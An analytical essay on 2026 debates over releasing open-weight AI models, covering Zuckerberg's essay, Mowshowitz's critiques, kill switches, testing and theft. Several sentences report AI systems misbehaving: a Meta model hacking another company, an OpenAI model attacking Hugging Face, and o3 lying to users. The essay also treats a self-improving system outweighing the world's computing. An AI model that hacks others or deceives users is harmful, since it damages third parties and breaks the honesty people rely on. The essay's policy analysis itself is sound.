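In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg takes superintelligence more seriously than he used to. In 2024 he told Patel that he didn't think "the runaway case" was particularly likely. A year later Mowshowitz joked, in a line quoted in *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion*, that by "superintelligence" Zuckerberg meant "cool tricks with smart glasses and LLMs and algorithmic feeds". That description fits the 2026 essay less well, although one of its examples is an agent planning baking recipes. Zuckerberg now worries that an AI system able to improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence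 from each gigawatt of power. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing.

If a system has a share *s* of the world's computing and uses it *k* times as efficiently as everyone else, it has more effective computing power than the rest of the world combined when *ks* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/(*k* + 1). With Zuckerberg's figure of 100 for *k*, the threshold is just under 1% of the world's computing.

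Publishing the weights of an older model would do little about this, and Zuckerberg doesn't suggest that it would. He hopes several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time. He also wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. But a majority may not be enough. If 10% of the capacity goes to a self-improving system that becomes 100 times as efficient, that system has about eleven times the effective power of the other 90%. The plan works only if people's agents quickly get the same improvements, and Zuckerberg doesn't explain what would guarantee that.

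Zuckerberg also reasons that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of aligning them with people's interests. On the podcast, recorded six days before the essay appeared, Mowshowitz had recalled a counterexample. People kept using OpenAI's o3 model although it lied to them, because it was the best reasoning model available. People can use a product widely because it is useful enough to outweigh its faults, even if no one has fixed them.

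### Who restrains the defenders

Mowshowitz's own position has a serious gap. In April 2024 he wrote that a level playing field depends on the superiority of the United States, its allies and certain companies, and that "some restrictions and concentrated power must ensure our freedom". If defence requires a stronger party, somebody has to stop that party from abusing its strength, and in his two Llama posts he says very little about who would. He asks labs to protect their models from theft, which keeps outsiders away from the weights but doesn't restrain the people who already control them. Competition among the labs keeps their prices down, but it would be little protection against a government that took control of all of them.

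Mowshowitz didn't trust Meta with people's data and relationships, yet his argument about moderation implies that users should be glad Meta has the better AI. Closed labs have also been a source of danger, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that one of Meta's own models had hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published the essay.

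Some of Meta's critics defend openness for this reason. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026) has worked to destroy Meta's business model, but it called open-source AI vital against "a future in which oligarchs control everything". Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) calls Zuckerberg "the last person you should trust to deliver it". Open weights suit these critics because a downloaded model gives journalists, dissidents and small companies a tool that a lab can't switch off, though it won't stop a lab that has a far stronger model.

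In August 2026, Mowshowitz said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that one dominant AI would make some things easier, because its controllers could keep areas of life for human decisions without worrying that a more ruthless rival would overtake them. But he acknowledged that "some group of people" would then be making those decisions, and he had no good answer to who they should be. He thought people faced bad options and usually chose the one whose dangers they understood least, and that the best response was to slow down.

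Mowshowitz did suggest some restraints on the labs. He would hold a developer strictly liable if its AI did something that would be a crime for a person acting with intent. That would discourage reckless releases but wouldn't restrain a company that lawfully used its lead to dominate others. He would also waive antitrust law so that labs could test one another's models and agree on safety measures, though this might make it easier for them to agree on other things too. The most relevant restraint, which he suggested only tentatively, was a limit on how much computing a lab may use to run a model it hasn't released, which would make a secret lead less useful.

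None of these would restrain the government that enforces them, and neither would Zuckerberg's proposals. He would have Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases, though he acknowledges that he controls the company. In his essay, he warns about government tyranny but also proposes giving the government early access to the most powerful models and "potentially some period of advantage" over the public in using them.

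## What follows from a release that cannot be undone

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model responsible for the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). If the model's weights had already been public, everyone else's copies would still have worked after OpenAI deleted its own.

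A developer that publishes weights cannot find or delete every copy. In July 2024 Zuckerberg said he expected to release an image-capable version of Llama everywhere except the European Union, and Mowshowitz replied that people there would use it anyway. Users can also train away a published model's safeguards. A provider that keeps its weights private can screen requests and shut down accounts, as *Media Monitor* (2026) noted in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

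Members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would require large providers to be able to shut down a model in a crisis. Mowshowitz supported the bill but pointed out that open-weight models "very obviously, cannot have a kill switch". The bill covers only models that a company hosts, not downloaded copies.

### Testing the model people will have

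In his July 2024 post, Mowshowitz argued that developers should test a model differently when its release cannot be undone. Meta had reported that Llama 3.1 gave "insignificant uplift" to people attempting cyberattacks or trying to make chemical or biological weapons. He would accept that result only in part, and only if the testers had used a version without safeguards. He argued that testers should also have been able to fine-tune the model and connect it to other software, because "you must test the thing you are irreversibly causing to exist".

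Meta's tests were still useful to a company that wanted to put Llama in a product without embarrassing itself. Such a company would keep the safeguards on and could add the filters Meta supplied, but Meta couldn't make anyone else use those filters. Joshua Saxe, who worked on security at Meta, replied to another critic that Meta had published its security tests and a paper explaining them. Outsiders can therefore check the work, but publishing it doesn't settle whether Meta tested the right version.

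Even a thorough test covers only what people know how to do with a model at the time. They may later find better ways to fine-tune it or build better tools around it, so the same weights can become more dangerous after release. The developer of a closed model can test it again and withdraw it. Running a model as a closed service for a few months before releasing the weights would help somewhat, but if the safeguards stay on, the developer learns little about what the model does without them.

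### Mowshowitz's estimates

In April 2024, Mowshowitz estimated that the 405B release was between 99% and 99.9% likely to be directly safe, assuming that nobody would otherwise ever publish a 4-level model. If other developers were going to publish similar models anyway, he put the figure above 99.9%, because Meta's release would then add less to the danger.

In July, after the release, his figure was still over 99%. He even saw some value in finding out early whether such a model caused trouble, while the damage would be limited and developers could still decide not to repeat the mistake.

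Mowshowitz worried more about later models. When Meta released Llama 2, he had said he was concerned about Llama 4. He expected that if Meta kept publishing stronger models, one would eventually be dangerous enough to risk a catastrophe, and he thought tests like Meta's would very probably miss the danger. Each release also pressured other labs to move faster, and Zuckerberg's rhetoric made it harder for Meta to stop publishing its models.

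Two years later, in *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz considered Moonshot AI's plan to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 model. He estimated a 10% chance that people would regret allowing this and about a 2% chance that it would be "a rather serious mistake". These figures aren't exactly comparable with those from 2024, because "regret" isn't the opposite of "directly safe", but he was plainly more worried. All of these numbers are personal judgements with no calculation behind them.

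### How much permanence can matter

A made-up example, from neither Mowshowitz nor Zuckerberg, shows how permanence can change the decision. Suppose a model brings 1 unit of benefit a month for 36 months. There is a 1% chance that it also does 200 units of harm a month, which nobody would discover for two months.

| | The developer can recall it | The developer cannot recall it |
|---|---|---|
| Months of harm, if the model is harmful | 2 | 36 |
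| Expected harm | 0.01 × 200 × 2 = 4 | 0.01 × 200 × 36 = 72 |
| Expected benefit | just under 36 | 36 |
| Worth releasing? | Yes | No |

The model is equally likely to be harmful in both columns. With these numbers, a release is worthwhile up to about an 8% chance of harm if the developer can recall the model, but only up to 0.5% if it can't. A model with a 1% chance of harm would therefore be worth releasing only if the developer could recall it.

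The result depends heavily on how long the harm lasts. If defenders could end it within 18 months, the release's benefits would at least equal its harms, even without a recall. That is plausible for many software flaws, which companies can patch. If the damage comes all at once, as it might with a pandemic, recalling the model afterwards hardly helps, but a closed provider might prevent the harm by refusing the dangerous request.

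If somebody else will publish an equally dangerous model six months later, the first developer's release adds only six months of both benefit and expected harm. That is 6 units of benefit and 12 of expected harm, so the release is still a bad idea, though the stakes are smaller.

### What it would take to control a released model

Mowshowitz argued that because an open-weight release cannot be undone, it could lead to the concentrated power Zuckerberg said it would prevent. If a published model proved intolerably dangerous, a government would have to stop people running copies they already had. He thought this could require "monitoring of every computer everywhere", which he considered dystopian. A government able to do that would have far more power over ordinary people than one that could only stop a few companies publishing their strongest models.

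In April 2024 Mowshowitz discussed a less drastic proposal by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who supports openness. Critch wanted society to be able to withstand whatever the released models could do, starting with control over large computing resources. People would still run dangerous AIs, but without enough computing power the AIs could do only limited damage.

Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal as the kind of debate people should be having, but thought carrying it out would be much harder than preventing the release. He compared it to managing a pandemic after failing to suppress it. Governments would need the same control over data centres that they could have used to stop the model from being trained, plus more intrusive controls. An AI might spread its work across many networked machines, so he guessed that monitoring would have to reach personal computers or even phones. He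 also didn't trust anyone to secure the data centres.

Critch's plan would do most against dangers that need scale, such as a million AI agents working together. Mowshowitz may have overstated how easy the plan is to evade, because splitting a large model across home computers is slow. But one copy could be enough for someone who wants help making a weapon, and by late 2026 a pair of desktop computers could run a strong open model. Controls on data centres wouldn't affect that person. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

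Limiting releases would take more power than Mowshowitz's comparison suggests, because the limit would have to cover every lab able to build such a model, including those in China. That probably means an international agreement and inspections of data centres, which are still much less intrusive than inspecting everyone's laptop. Governments might also refuse both kinds of inspection and put up with the damage, so a dangerous release would not necessarily lead to mass surveillance.

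### Theft and publication

Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that China would steal closed models anyway, so keeping them closed achieved little. Mowshowitz agreed that security at the labs was "woefully inadequate" but thought the remedy was to improve it. He quoted Arthur Breitman, who pointed out that China had failed to copy several important military technologies, such as nuclear submarine propeller design.

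Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, thought that releasing the 405B model was beneficial but rejected this argument for it. A government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, whereas publishing the model gives it to everyone, including criminals and terrorists who could never have stolen it. Heim also thought weights were easier to protect than code or research ideas because the files are so large.

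A model's size helps protect it from theft only if somebody is watching the network. Copying the 405B model's 810 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than two hours. A lab that limits how much data can leave its servers could slow the copying to weeks and have a good chance of noticing it.

Mowshowitz also argued that if Zuckerberg is right that nobody can protect a model from theft, any dangerous model will end up in the wrong hands once it exists. Someone who believes that should want to be able to stop dangerous models before anyone builds them. Zuckerberg seemed instead to assume that China would steal the models and then keep them from everyone else, including America's allies.

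Heim's distinction is more convincing than Zuckerberg's claim. If China stole a closed model, the theft would undo much of the national security benefit of keeping it closed, but most people who might misuse the model still couldn't get it.

### Whether the world gets a warning

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, thinks people may get enough warning of the danger. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If developers learn to align the closed models, those models would have six months to warn people about dangerous open ones and help them prepare. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a British government estimate that the gap in cybersecurity is four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, so the warning time may be shrinking.

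Alexander thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first small one, so he expects early misuse by criminals to serve as a warning. If criminals use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, he expects governments to ban the models long before the internet collapses. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most attempts by people without state backing have killed nobody, and AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an early attack that killed two people would be enough to bring on a ban.

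Such a ban would stop the next model, but the one used in the attack would still be available. Alexander's argument therefore works only if the model behind the small disaster can't also cause the large one. He thinks people who download weights today can use a model but can't improve on it the way a frontier lab could. This is mostly right about training a much stronger model, but better fine-tuning and software could still make the old one somewhat more capable.

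Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so quickly that perhaps nobody will attempt an attack while the models are only moderately helpful. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks both more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking alone will get the public's attention. Mowshowitz is less hopeful about biology, where he expects much less of a gradual warning than in hacking.

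A warning can also come too late. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic published a report in late September arguing that the model posed a major risk of cyberattacks. By then nobody could withdraw the model, whether or not Anthropic was right.

Alexander is officially neutral about open weights. He expects that a campaign to restrict them in advance would fail, and that AI safety advocates would lose influence they need for other things. That is a reasonable political judgement, but it doesn't show that waiting is safe, and he admits he could be wrong.

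### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, is the clearest industry answer to the point that a release cannot be undone. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google. The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that attackers will have advanced AI and defenders need comparable models.

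They also argue, much as Zuckerberg does, that relying on a few closed models is risky, because those models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect and a small number of providers become "single points of failure". The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for this, but it also shows that a closed developer can deactivate a model after a failure, as OpenAI did.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply three days after the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought open weights might carry a higher risk than closed ones because developers can't easily monitor how people use them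 and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with weaker models exempt. He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, and thought developers should find out by testing before release. He added that China would have to take part for this to work.

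Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia makes chips and Microsoft rents out computing power, so cheap models help their businesses, while Anthropic charges for access to closed models. Mowshowitz mocked the letter on these grounds in *AI #179 Part 2*, quoting someone who looked forward to Microsoft publishing the code for Windows. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models but signed anyway, which he took as evidence that signing required them to give nothing up.

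The signatories accept that nobody can reverse a release but don't say what should happen if one goes badly wrong. Amodei's proposal at least puts the decision before the release, when someone can still change it. But it depends on the tests being good enough, and Mowshowitz complained in 2024 that Meta's were not.

Amodei also mentioned research on training models in separable parts, which might let a developer leave dangerous knowledge out of the published version. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Mowshowitz doubted that the knowledge would stay out once people fine-tuned the model, or that every developer would agree to weaken its product. The host, Nathan Labenz, replied that developers might not have a choice, because the Chinese government already reviews models before release.

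### The cost of keeping weights private

Published weights can't be taken back, which seems to favour withholding them at first, since a developer can still publish later. But waiting may also do lasting harm, as customers get used to one provider, rivals go out of business, and the leading companies use their income to get further ahead. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warned in its analysis of Anthropic's proposals that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors from getting advanced AI.

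Alexander also takes this seriously. He thinks open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and that without them people could end up as "corporate serfs". That is one reason he wants to give defenders of open models the chance to prove him wrong.

If withholding a model leaves customers dependent on a few suppliers, a later release can repair some of the damage, because customers will switch to a good free model when one arrives. A decisive lead by one lab might be permanent, but publishing a model that is months behind the leader's does little to prevent that. The hardest case is a lab that is about to pull far ahead of everyone else, because publishing its model might be the only way to keep power spread out, but that model is also the one most likely to be too dangerous to publish.

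Open models also reach the market when American companies withhold theirs. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States will leave the field to China unless it makes safer open models a national priority. This is a good reason to publish models that are safe enough, but the example of the rival's release in six months suggests that it is a poor reason to publish a dangerous one first.

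Mowshowitz does not support every restriction on open models. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models in the United States, and he was "absolutely not in favor of this". In *On Kimi K3* he disagreed with an Axios reporter's claim that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic, because he saw plenty of competition from other companies outside China. He still thought a ban was much too blunt, but he was more open to keeping Chinese models out of critical infrastructure.

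### The limit Mowshowitz would accept

Mowshowitz rejected Zuckerberg's choice between open models and none, calling a world without them "a fever dream". He had suggested ordinary safety rules and an upper limit on capability instead. The limit would apply "at a given time", so it could rise as defences improved. Most open models would never come near it.

Mowshowitz criticised Zuckerberg for not naming a threshold beyond which a model is too capable to release, but his own posts don't name one either. In April he wrote that sensible people were really just "talking price", meaning that they were arguing over where that threshold should be. In July he noted that Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train the 405B model, which put it below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but he didn't propose the bill's threshold as his own.

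A fixed amount of computing would be a poor limit because developers keep learning to do more with it. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 turned computing into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. If that is right, 10²⁶ calculations now achieve what used to take 2.5 × 10²⁶.

By 2026 Mowshowitz could at least name a model he considered too dangerous to publish. He thought publishing Anthropic's Claude Mythos, or anything equal to it, would be far more dangerous than publishing Kimi K3, because Mythos could combine many skills and carry out cyberattacks by itself at scale. In July he expected an open model to reach that level by the end of the year unless the Chinese government intervened. This example gives a rough idea of his limit for hacking but little idea of his limit for biology, and it doesn't give regulators a test they could apply to the next model.

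"Ordinary safety rules" can also conflict with open weights. OpenAI can easily follow a rule that a company must be able to shut its model down, but anyone who has published the weights cannot. For models that need such a rule, applying it to open and closed developers alike would amount to a ban on open weights. Mowshowitz accepted this in 2026, when he wrote that no law can let people publish any model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks.
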